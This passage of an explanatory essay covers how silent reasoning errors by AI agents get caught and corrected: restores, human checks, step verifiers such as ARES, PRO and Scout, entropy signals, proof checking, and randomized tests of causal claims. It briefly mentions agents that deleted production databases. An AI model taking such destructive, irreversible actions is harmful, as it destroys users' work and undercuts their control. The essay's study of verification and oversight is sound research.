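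Replit made similar changes after Lemkin's loss, including automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation protects the production database from deletion even when everyone involved holds the same false belief, because the agent can't reach that database.

### Restoring a saved state

Some systems save an agent's own state at intervals so that it can return to a point before an error and continue from there. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the 95 failed runs, and it labelled 35 as recoverable this way. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

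Nobody reran the agents, so these are judgments about what would have happened. They may be somewhat pessimistic, because a model restarted from the same point does not always continue the same way, as Zhu and colleagues found when they restarted mathematics solutions. But an agent that has blamed the wrong cause will probably blame it again if all the evidence it has still supports that explanation.

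Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse what it did to the outside world. The sample can't show how much this matters, because in 92 of the 95 runs no agent touched a shared or third-party system. When agents do touch such systems, a restore can add to the damage. For example, a restored agent has no memory of having made a payment, so it may pay again. Similarly, Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Attaching a unique key to each request lets the receiving service recognize a repeat, and in another benchmark this lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

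PocketOS ran into the same kind of mismatch when it restored its database from a three-month-old copy. Its newest customers were missing from the copy, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them.

### What a ten-minute check is worth

Suppose an agent is about to take an action with a 4% chance of destroying 200 hours of work. A ten-minute check by a person beforehand would catch half of the errors that lead to the loss.

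- Without the check, the expected loss is 0.04 × 200 = 8 hours.
- With the check, it is 0.02 × 200 = 4 hours, plus ten minutes for the check, or about 4.2 hours.

The check takes ten minutes and saves four hours on average. Even if the chance of a loss were only 1 in 600, the check would save as much time as it takes, since 1/600 × 0.5 × 200 hours is ten minutes.

That is a strong case for checking dangerous actions, but not for checking every action. If only one action in 100 carries this risk, checking all 100 takes nearly 17 hours to save four. The dangerous actions therefore have to be identified first. If a keyword scan chooses what to check and misses 77% of them, the audit's figure, the average saving per dangerous action falls from four hours to 55 minutes.

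A check that catches half of the errors can still miss every error of one kind. Suppose three of the four percentage points come from slips, such as a mistyped folder name, and one comes from false causal judgments. A check that catches two thirds of the slips and none of the causal errors catches half of the errors overall. Causal errors then make up half of the remaining risk, up from a quarter.

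A backup doesn't have this weakness. Suppose it works nine times out of ten and limits the loss to 10 hours when it does. The expected loss is then 0.04 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200) = 1.16 hours, even though the backup prevents no mistakes. Adding the ten-minute check would lower this to about 45 minutes, including the time spent checking. These figures hold only if someone notices the loss while the backup still exists.

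## Finding the mistake by checking the reasoning

Correcting a silent error takes three separate steps: noticing that the run failed, locating the first mistake, and repairing it. The shop's owner might notice after a week that slow hours are as common as ever. The owner would then have to find the line where the agent compared all the hours together, and the agent would have to split the hours by traffic and redo everything after that line.

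Succeeding at one of these jobs doesn't guarantee success at the next. The owner can know that the diagnosis was wrong without knowing why, and an agent that restarts from the right place may make the same mistake again. Many tools for locating mistakes start from a run that someone already knows has failed, but when the error is silent, nobody knows the run has failed.

### Judging every step

A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a step or a result is correct. Early verifiers for mathematics scored whole solutions. In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues established the modern *process reward model*, a verifier trained on labels for individual steps. *ProcessBench*, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, made locating mistakes a standard test. In this test, a verifier must find the earliest wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem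 or report that there is none. Several process reward models did poorly on its harder problems.

To find the first error, a verifier has to judge every step up to and including it correctly. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested this on chains of seven to ten logical steps. GPT-5 judged 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of chains. For Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94.1% and 82.5%. If the error is at step four and the verdicts are independent, the expected rates of finding it are 0.866⁴ = 56% and 0.941⁴ = 78%, so compounding mistakes on individual steps accounts for most of the gap between the two measures.

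Chi and Wang made their flawed chains by corrupting one step of a correct chain and recomputing the later steps from the corrupted result. They used a logic program to confirm that the corrupted step did not follow from the earlier ones. A verifier trained on these chains learns exactly which step is wrong, even though the later steps are consistent with it. Training on 20,000 examples raised a small Llama model's average score on *ProcessBench* from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still poor.

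### Accepting only sound premises

A verifier that reads a whole chain at once may accept a step because it follows from an earlier mistake. ARES, a method from *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), judges each claim only from premises that have already passed. It works as follows:

1. The facts in the question, or *base claims*, are the starting premises.
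2. An *entailment model*, usually a language model with a suitable prompt, estimates the probability that the current premises support the next claim.
3. ARES adds the claim to the premises with that probability, as if by tossing a weighted coin.
4. It continues to the end of the chain, then repeats the whole pass many times. A claim's score is its average probability over all passes.

Suppose the agent in the shop makes four claims, and the entailment model gives the second a probability of 0.4. It gives the third 0.9 if the second is among the premises, and 0 otherwise. The fourth follows with certainty from the third and has no other support.

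| Claim | Score if the checker accepts all earlier claims | ARES score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow hours were more common with the feature on | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. The feature was slowing the service | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3. Without the feature, about 16% of hours will be slow | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 4. The shop will have about 100 fewer slow hours in every 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

In 100 passes, the second claim becomes a premise about 40 times, and the third about 36 times. A checker that accepts all earlier claims rates one step as doubtful and the next two as good. ARES also treats every claim that depends on the second as doubtful.

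More passes make the scores more precise. For a chain of m claims, ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) passes keep every score within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with ten claims, 265 passes keep every score within 0.1 of its exact value with at least 90% probability. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the entailment model wrongly accepts a claim, more passes will repeat the mistake.

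You et al. give a four-step example with abstract rules, such as one for deriving AZ from H3. The model derives H3 and AZ correctly, then uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive SG, and finally applies a real rule to SG. A judge that read the whole chain rejected the invented rule but accepted the last step. ARES scored the last two steps 0 and the first two 0.79 and 0.82.

The next table compares the two methods on four sets of chains. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing sound and unsound steps. A perfect score is 1.

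| Chains | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Whole-chain judge, GPT-4o-mini | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Whole-chain judge, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning traces) | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| ClaimTrees (abstract rules) | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.502 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.517 | 0.366 |

ARES is clearly better on the last two sets, but You and colleagues built these themselves so that an early error would spread. On PRMBench, the whole-chain judge does as well or better. On DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, a simpler checker that accepts all earlier claims scored 0.699, almost the same as ARES. Dropping unsound premises therefore can't explain much of ARES's lead over the judge on that set. The judge sometimes returned the wrong number of scores, which may explain some of the lead. Both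 models are also small and fairly old.

### Frontier judges on long runs

An agent's run is harder to check than a short chain of logic, because a step can be wrong about the environment as well as about what follows from what. Rahman and colleagues tested six large models as judges on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs that they selected from the trajectories they had analyzed. Each judge read a run and gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. The table shows how often a judge chose the annotators' step in flawed runs, and how often it came within three steps of it (±3), in percent:

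| Judge | Software repair | Software repair, ±3 | Computer use | Computer use, ±3 | Biological data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 36.8 |
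| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 52.6 |

In each of the two larger groups, every judge located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. The biological runs were much shorter, and a typical flawed one had about 12 steps. Newer models may do better, but a perfect score isn't realistic because human annotators sometimes disagreed about which step contained the first mistake.

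Judges also miss many flawed runs altogether. In software repair, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 97 of the 306 flawed runs, and it named the right step in 22 of those 97.

The published scores make noticing a failure look much easier, partly because so many of the runs are flawed. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of flawed runs that a judge flags with the share of flagged runs that are actually flawed. A judge that flagged every run without reading any would score 85.7% in computer use and 67.5% in software repair. The best scores were 88.2% and 69.9%, and five of the six judges scored below 67.5% in software repair.

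The judges make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the flawed computer-use runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 80% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the clean software repair runs but missed two thirds of the flawed ones.

### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Because the annotators had labelled steps as right or wrong without giving reasons, the team gave the labels to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote an analysis of each run and tried again until its verdicts matched them. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses on 1,904 runs of software repair and computer use. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote four analyses of each run and was rewarded for verdicts that matched the labels.

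The reward was difficult to design because about 91% of the steps in the training data are correct. Requiring a perfect set of verdicts would almost never give a reward for a long run. The obvious alternative is to average two *recalls*: R_c, the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone, and R_i, the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead. The difference shows up in a run with 27 correct and three incorrect steps:

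| Verdicts | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Marks every step incorrect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catches one mistake, wrongly flags 12 steps | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Catches two mistakes, wrongly flags three steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, a verifier in training could learn to mark every step as correct, because that gets a higher reward than a poor attempt to find mistakes. With the product, a poor attempt still gets some reward, while marking all the steps the same way gets none.

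The product also gives Scout nothing to learn from when none of its four analyses of a run catches a mistake, because this type of training compares the analyses with each other and they all score zero. The product therefore makes up only 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on whether Scout correctly judged the run as a whole to be flawed or clean. For clean runs, a score for marking every step as correct replaces the product.

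Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and that it can still locate failures in the biological runs, although its training data did not cover biology. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of tasks in a single attempt. The attempts Scout chose solved 90.2%, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent without it.

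Choosing among attempts is less useful against causal errors. An agent can make five attempts in a sandbox, but not on a shop's live website. If the agent wrongly blames the feature in all five attempts, choosing among them doesn't help.

### From the visible error to its origin

A verifier that checks steps in order usually blames the first one it rejects, although the real mistake may have looked fine and caused trouble only later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, present a method, PRO, that looks for the origin in three stages:

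1. For each step, PRO checks whether the step follows from what came before and whether it is a valid basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes only the first of these checks, PRO breaks it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks them again.
3. Once PRO has found where the trouble becomes visible, a language model proposes up to five possible origins. PRO rewrites each of them, checks whether the inconsistency disappears, and uses the results to choose one.

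The third stage, a small experiment on the reasoning trace, matters most. Without it, one model's success rate at finding the first error in flawed mathematics solutions fell from 68% to 45%, below the 56% it reached without any of PRO's additions.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with a method that only checks forward, using four models. On school mathematics, PRO's gains were small, from zero to about six percentage points. On medical reasoning, PRO found 27% to 42% of first errors, compared with 12% to 34% for the forward method, but it also raised more false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO wrongly flagged 51% of the error-free medical traces, while the forward method flagged 41%.

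Another approach is to map which steps use the results of which others. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents. The method records requests and replies, as well as less explicit links, such as a calculation that uses a number from an earlier message. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and what later steps did with it. Finally, it picks the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

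In one run, an agent retrieved a table of top films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the team reported five shared films instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, since the table was correct and the final answer only repeated a wrong count.

On 184 failed runs from a benchmark called Who&When, the method found the exact step of the decisive error in 52.7% of cases with its best model. The strongest competitor found 43.5%, and prompting a model once with the whole run found 17.9%. When Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how errors spread from the last stage but kept the same list of suspects, accuracy fell to 40.2%. In the longest runs, with 33 to 130 steps, the full method found only 17.2% of the decisive errors.

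Its accuracy was 80.3% on a second benchmark, whose creators inserted the errors deliberately. The single prompt reached 69.7% there, about four times its score on the first benchmark. Many of the runs were short, which probably helped, and inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

Deng and colleagues also used the diagnoses to improve written instructions for spreadsheet work. On 100 new tasks, agents with those instructions had a success rate 6 to 15 percentage points higher than agents whose instructions came from the standard method. The improved instructions help with later tasks but do not repair the failed run.

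In the bakery example, the assistant's later steps are all consistent with its belief about the banner, so PRO would probably find no inconsistency to trace. The method in *Defa* would need someone to report that the run had failed.

### Hesitation and agreement

A model's uncertainty may reveal a mistake without anyone checking the content. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The *entropy* of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, is high when the model is undecided. With two possible continuations, it is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99%. In the failed mathematics solutions Zhu and colleagues examined, average entropy rose sharply at the passage where the reasoning first went wrong.

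Their method, GUARD, uses these spikes to decide when to intervene. When a new passage starts with unusually high entropy for that solution, the model writes three short continuations. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

The spikes came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on competition problems, and an average difference doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would produce. The signal is also poorly suited to causal errors. An agent may confidently write that working out suggestions slows a website. GUARD would then not intervene, and if it did, it would favor the most confident continuation.

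Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, combine several signals. By a silent failure they mean a correct answer with invalid reasoning. In their example, an item bought for $40 sells for $55. The model calculates 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment", and gives the correct profit of $15. Their score has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

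- *Step validity*: whether each step follows from the earlier ones, with extra weight on the weakest step.
- *Support*: whether the reasoning implies the answer, and whether changing an important step changes the answer as expected.
- *Consensus*: how often the model gives the same answer in 16 attempts.
- *Stability*: how similar the reasoning is among attempts with the same answer.

The score is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each part to a power and multiplies the results. If one part is 0 and the others are 0.9, an ordinary average is 0.68, but the geometric mean is 0.

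Shukla and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it on mathematics, but no results. A solution also gets no score unless at least two of the changed steps are usable. If each attempted change has a 55% chance of being usable, three attempts will produce fewer than two usable changes 43% of the time.

The agent in the shop could do well on three of the four parts. It would probably blame the feature in most attempts, for much the same reasons, and its answer does depend on those reasons. The fourth part, step validity, could lower the score only if a verifier objects to the causal claim.

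### False alarms

Checking every step creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent. It would then pass only 21% (0.95³⁰) of runs with 30 correct steps and wrongly flag the other 79%. To wrongly flag only 5% of these runs, it could flag no more than about 0.17% of correct steps.

If one run in ten contains a mistake and the verifier catches all of them, 100 runs produce ten true alarms and about 71 false ones. People who have to investigate all 81 will probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

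Real alarms are unlikely to be independent. If they came in bursts of three, with the same 5% of steps flagged overall, only about 39% of clean runs would contain an alarm. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) shows how bursts can arise. Its tool, ReasonDiag, splits a reasoning trace into sentences and records which sentences depend on which. It checks factual claims by searching the web and inferences with a logic solver. It also marks a sentence as affected if it relies on an earlier sentence that is wrong.

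In a test on 13 traces, 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from this last rule. The tool had wrongly rejected an early sentence, and the rule then rejected correct sentences that depended on it. ARES has a similar weakness in principle, because wrongly rejecting a sound claim lowers the score of every claim that relies on it.

On average, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the wrong sentences, and 31% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues argue that missed errors are worse than false alarms, since a user can trace a burst of false alarms back to the sentence that started it and dismiss them all together. That is reasonable for someone studying a single trace, but much less so for a company whose agents complete thousands of runs a day.

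### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check every step with near certainty. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof with 1,000 steps is about as trustworthy as one with ten, because the chance of overlooking a mistake doesn't grow with the number of steps. The checker also rejects a valid argument that leaves out a step, but the author can fill the gap and try again.

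OpenAI's October 2026 release shows why checking the reasoning is useful. The company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

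A sign error is easy to overlook in a long argument because the algebra after it can all be correct. A proof checker rejects the step where the sign changes without a reason. But it can't verify that the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. If the wrong sign is already in the theorem's statement, and that statement happens to be true, the proof will pass.

### A valid derivation from a causal premise

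A proof about the shop would have the same limitation in a more serious form. If the percentages in the records are exact, a proof checker could confirm both of these statements:

- If the link between the feature and slow hours is entirely due to the feature's effect, 15.7% of hours will be slow after its removal.
- If traffic is the only common cause of the feature's use and of slow hours, and slow hours don't affect the feature's use, 26% of hours will be slow after its removal.

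Each forecast follows from the records and the rules for interventions. The forecasts differ because they start from different premises, and checking the derivations can't show which premise is true of the shop.

ARES relies on its premises in the same way. You et al. assume that someone has already confirmed the base claims by other means. If the agent includes "nothing else explains the link" among them, its whole argument will pass. Even without that premise, the result depends on the probability the entailment model assigns to the causal claim, which was 0.4 in the four-step example. Another model might assign it 0.95, which would raise the last two scores from 0.36 to 0.86.

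A strict logic solver would reject the claim that the feature slows the service, because the records don't imply it. But it would also reject the claim in a shop where the feature does slow the service, so a rejection doesn't show whether the conclusion is true or false.

The alarm can still be useful if it makes the agent write down the missing premise. The shop's owner might accept "the feature is slowing the service" without question. But if the agent writes "nothing else explains why slow hours are more common when the feature is on", the owner may remember that staff switch the feature on when the shop is busy.

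## Finding the mistake by testing the causal claim

Anyone can test the claim that nothing else explains the slow hours by switching the feature off. If the feature causes them, they will become rarer whenever it is off, no matter who switched it off or why. If staff merely use the feature at busy times, slow hours will be as common as before. The agent in the shop could have found out which was true without rereading its reasoning, but it would first have needed to work out what to expect if it was wrong.

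### Rival causes and their predictions

To make a causal judgment testable, the agent names other causes that could have produced the same records, works out what each would lead to under some test, and chooses a test for which the answers differ. In the shop, 39.1% of hours were slow with the feature on and 15.7% with it off. At least four explanations fit that gap:

| Explanation | Gap after splitting the hours by traffic | Gap when a coin toss sets the feature |
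|---|---|---|
| The feature slows the service | Remains | Remains |
| Heavy traffic slows the service, and staff use the feature when traffic is heavy | Disappears | Disappears |
| Slow pages make the system switch the feature on | Remains | Disappears |
| The log loses fast hours while the feature is on | Remains | Remains |

Splitting the hours takes little effort, so it should come before any experiment. In the shop example, the split makes the gap disappear, which only the traffic explanation predicts. Neither the split nor an experiment can distinguish a harmful feature from a faulty log, because a log that fails to record fast hours will keep missing them during an experiment. Telling them apart requires another record of page speeds, such as one from an outside monitoring company.

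If the agent has to pay for its tests, it can calculate which one is worth most. Let π be the probabilities it gives to the explanations, and H(π) their entropy. The expected information from a test with possible results r is:

H(π) − Σ_r P(r) H(π | r)

With four equally likely explanations, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The coin-toss experiment would remove 1 bit on average and the split would remove 0.81, so the experiment is slightly more informative but takes much more work.

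Roy and Parbhoo use this formula in a system that queries a language model. The model proposes several causal diagrams, and a separate program picks the yes-or-no question about an intervention whose answer should best help identify the right diagram. After each answer, the program updates each diagram's probability. On a set of problems about what follows from stated correlations, the method raised one model's F1 score from 34.2 to 93.2.

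But in this system the model answers the questions itself, and nobody intervenes on anything. That works when the stated facts already determine the answer. The shop's agent, though, would have said yes if asked whether removing the feature would make slow hours rarer. Roy and Parbhoo also report good results on larger problems, but the correct answer to all of those is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

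### Switching the feature at random

Suppose the agent leaves the stored customer data alone and plans 200 hours of testing, with the feature on for 100 randomly chosen hours and off for the other 100. If the feature accounts for the whole gap, about 39 of the "on" hours and 16 of the "off" hours should be slow. If traffic accounts for it, about 26 hours in each group should be slow.

The standard error of the difference between two shares is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀). With both shares at 26% and 100 hours in each group, it is 6.2 percentage points. The two predictions differ by 23.4 points, or almost four standard errors. If the agent sets the threshold halfway between them, at 11.7 points, it has about a 3% chance of choosing the wrong explanation, whichever one is true.

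Suppose 27 of the "on" hours and 25 of the "off" hours are slow. This result is about 400 times as probable under the traffic explanation as under the agent's. The result the agent got when it checked the service after dusk was almost equally probable under both explanations.

The standard error assumes that the hours are independent, but a sale can keep a whole afternoon busy. Randomizing each hour separately mostly solves this, because such afternoons then contain hours of both kinds. The problem is worse if one hour affects the next, for example when customers who gave up in a slow hour come back later. Longer blocks reduce this carry-over but provide fewer independent comparisons. With ten-hour blocks and a correlation of 0.3 between hours in the same block, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The standard error rises to about 12 points, which leaves the two predictions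 only two standard errors apart.

Staff also have to avoid touching the switch during the test. If they turn the feature on whenever the shop gets busy, busyness will confound the result again. The agent should fix the number of hours in advance, because stopping as soon as the gap looks convincing makes it more likely to mistake chance for a real effect.

A gap of two points would rule out the effect the agent claimed, but not a small one. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the feature could still be adding five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, the shop would need about 1,200 hours with each setting, or 100 days in all. A gap of 12 points would fit neither prediction well and might mean the feature causes some of the slow hours and traffic causes the rest.

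### Tests without an experiment

Often nobody can run such a test, for example because the outage is over or the suspected cause is a school holiday. Statisticians can test a causal claim against existing records in several ways, but none of them rules out every other explanation.

*Adjustment* compares cases that are alike in the suspected confounder and averages the results, as in the calculation that gave 26% for the shop. It can remove confounding only by variables that someone recorded accurately. If the traffic column were wrong for a random 10% of hours, adjusting for it would still leave 11 points of the original 23-point gap. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also hide a real effect. If the feature slowed pages by putting load on the database, comparing hours with equal load would make the feature look harmless.

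Choosing the right variables isn't enough either. In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) tested agents on simulated data with known causes. In an eleven-variable system, one standard agent found a valid set of variables to adjust for but still got the direction of every effect wrong.

A *negative control* is an outcome that the suspected cause can't affect but a confounder can. Queues on the shop's telephone line are an example, because the feature can't lengthen them but busy hours can. Suppose the line has long queues in 40% of busy hours and 5% of quiet ones. Long queues will then occur in 30% of hours with the feature on and 10% with it off, which should make the agent suspect that those hours differ in some other way. This wouldn't prove the feature harmless, since it could also be slowing the website. Equal queues wouldn't rule out all confounding either, since a weekly backup could slow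 the website without affecting the telephones.

In a *placebo test*, the analyst repeats the comparison at a time or place where the true effect must be zero. The agent that saw slow hours drop from 50% to 10% after dusk could check 20 earlier evenings when nobody had changed anything. If slow hours dropped just as much on those evenings, the improvement is no evidence for its diagnosis. The bakery assistant could have checked the previous school holiday, when there was no banner. Placebo tests are good at exposing recurring patterns, but they can't detect something that happened for the first time on the day of the real change. They may also miss a recurring pattern when there are few earlier cases to check.

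*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. One common measure is the *E-value*, which for a risk ratio RR is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)). Slow hours were 2.49 times as common with the feature on, so the E-value is 4.4. A confounder could explain the gap if it was at least 4.4 times as common with the feature on and made slow hours at least 4.4 times as likely. Traffic is strong enough, because busy hours were five times as common with the feature on and five times as likely to be slow. The calculation can't show whether such a confounder exists, so somebody who knows the shop has to judge whether a factor of four or five is plausible, as it obviously is for traffic.

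A comparison group can help when everything changes at once. Suppose the company has a second website that keeps the feature. Slow hours fall from 26% to 20% on the first site after the removal, and from 30% to 24% on the second over the same period. Both fall by six points, so the removal probably had no effect. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the two sites would have changed equally without the removal. The analyst can check whether they changed by similar amounts before the removal, but can't confirm that this would have continued.

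*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that audits economists' studies of the effects of climate policies. The program uses a language model to look for evidence on 11 requirements, including parallel trends and placebo tests. Zhang and colleagues planted 11 flaws in a short artificial study, one at a time. The program detected eight, and a keyword search detected two. In the three cases the program missed, they had deleted the supporting evidence, and the program found no relevant passage and gave no judgment.

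The program did less well on real papers. It declined to judge about 40% of the requirements in 26 economics papers, and in a pilot with five papers it gave a higher risk rating than human reviewers in 25 of 33 assessments. Zhang and colleagues stress that the program doesn't judge whether an effect is real. An agent could still use the same list of requirements to find its own unchecked assumptions.

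### Critiques that name a missing cause

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the rival cause, which the shop's agent failed to do. Chang and Geng tried supplying it from outside. They had six models accept or reject a causal claim in each of 1,360 short scenarios. In one, the US government had poison added to industrial alcohol during Prohibition, and the claim is that this significantly increased deaths from alcohol. GPT-4 Turbo accepted the claim. The benchmark's answer is to reject it, because strict enforcement could have led both to more poisoned alcohol and to more desperate drinking.

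Chang and Geng then returned to the questions each model had got wrong. They either asked "Are you sure this is correct?" or gave the model a critique that explained the flaw in its causal reasoning.

| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
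| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 mostly kept their answers when asked if they were sure, but mostly changed them after a critique. Chang and Geng conclude that these models resist a challenge that gives no reasons but respond to causal reasons.

The comparison isn't fair, however. The critique came from the benchmark's own answer key, and the prompt also told the model that its earlier answer was incorrect. On a yes-or-no question, that gives the answer away. Chang and Geng later tested the ingredients separately, with these results for GPT-4 Turbo:

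| What the model received | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% |
| Only the news that it was incorrect | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| That news and the benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% |
| A causal critique from a model that had not seen the answer | 55.9% | 0% |
| A similar critique without causal terms | 34.5% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from telling the model that it was wrong. Without that hint, a causal critique corrected hardly more answers than "Are you sure?", although it did better in another run (64.1% against 52.9%). The critique's clearer advantage is that it left all 49 correct answers in the test correct. Causal terms mattered for GPT-4 Turbo but made no real difference for GPT-5.2.

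The results for GPT-5.2 are shaky in other ways. Its rung collapse rate was only 3.7%, which left 50 wrong answers to correct. When Chang and Geng repeated the test two months later with the same model name and prompt, it got about 99% of the questions wrong, and asking "Are you sure?" corrected 93.8% of those. They suspect that the provider had changed the model, and advise against comparing the two runs. Such a large change may reflect how the model handled the prompt more than its grasp of causes.

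These correction rates also apply only to answers already known to be wrong. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to challenge every answer. Suppose GPT-5.2 gives 1,000 answers, of which 37 are wrong. At the rates in the original run, the critique would correct 29 of them but spoil 77 (8%) of the 963 right answers. "Are you sure?" would correct nine and spoil 193. The 8% is doubtful, because the paper says it comes from 20 answers, and no whole number of answers out of 20 is 8%. But even a much lower rate would cancel the benefit for a model that is usually right.

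Some models also did worse under a harsher critic. In a separate test with 1,000 scenarios per model, GPT-3.5 gave 16 fewer correct answers when the tone was authoritative rather than polite, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave seven fewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave six more. In the main experiment, Claude's drop from 100% to 83.3% amounts to two of its 12 wrong answers.

The scenarios also reward doubt, because the tempting answer is always wrong. A critic that objected to every causal claim would do very well, but it would raise the same objection in a shop where the feature really does slow the service. A critique can give the agent another possible cause to test, but the agent still needs the test to find out which cause is right.

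A critic also has to know something about the situation. Chang and Geng had a model judge 102 wrong answers by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge found associational reasoning in 36% of them when it could read the scenario, but in 14% when it saw only a diagram of the causal claims. A diagram with an arrow from the feature to slow hours doesn't show that staff switch the feature on when the shop is busy.

### Why voting repeats a shared mistake

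A popular way to make a model more reliable is to sample several answers and take the most common one. This works if the errors are independent, because different mistakes rarely lead to the same answer, but it fails if most samples take the same shortcut.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 5% of the time on the remaining tenth, where a shortcut misleads it. Its overall accuracy is 86%. If every answer had an independent 86% chance of being right, a majority vote among 15 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The real vote would be right only about 90% of the time, because it would correct nearly all of the occasional slips but reduce accuracy on the misleading questions from 5% to almost zero.

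Chang and Geng compared voting with other methods on the 170 questions that GPT-4 Turbo got wrong. Voting among three samples corrected 30.8% of the answers, choosing the model's most confident answer corrected 15.9%, and having the model revise its own work corrected 14.8%. Asking "Are you sure?" corrected 52.9%, more than any of these. A judge model classified 63% of the answers corrected by voting as still relying on associational reasoning, compared with 4% after a causal critique.

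This comparison puts voting at a disadvantage. The model's usual answer to each of the 170 questions is wrong, so more samples will tend to repeat it. A fair test would include questions that the model only sometimes gets wrong. The result does show that voting does not protect against mistakes the model makes consistently.

Asking different models helps less than it would if they made mistakes independently. If the six models had done so at the rates in the table, the expected number of the 1,360 questions that four or more of them got wrong would be less than one. In fact, four or more got 42 questions wrong, and all six got six of those wrong. Chang and Geng doubt the official answers to three of those six, so some of the agreement may reflect errors in the benchmark. Most of the 42 were about history, where many books give a single cause for an event and nobody can rerun the event. Models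 that learned from the same books are likely to repeat the same explanation.

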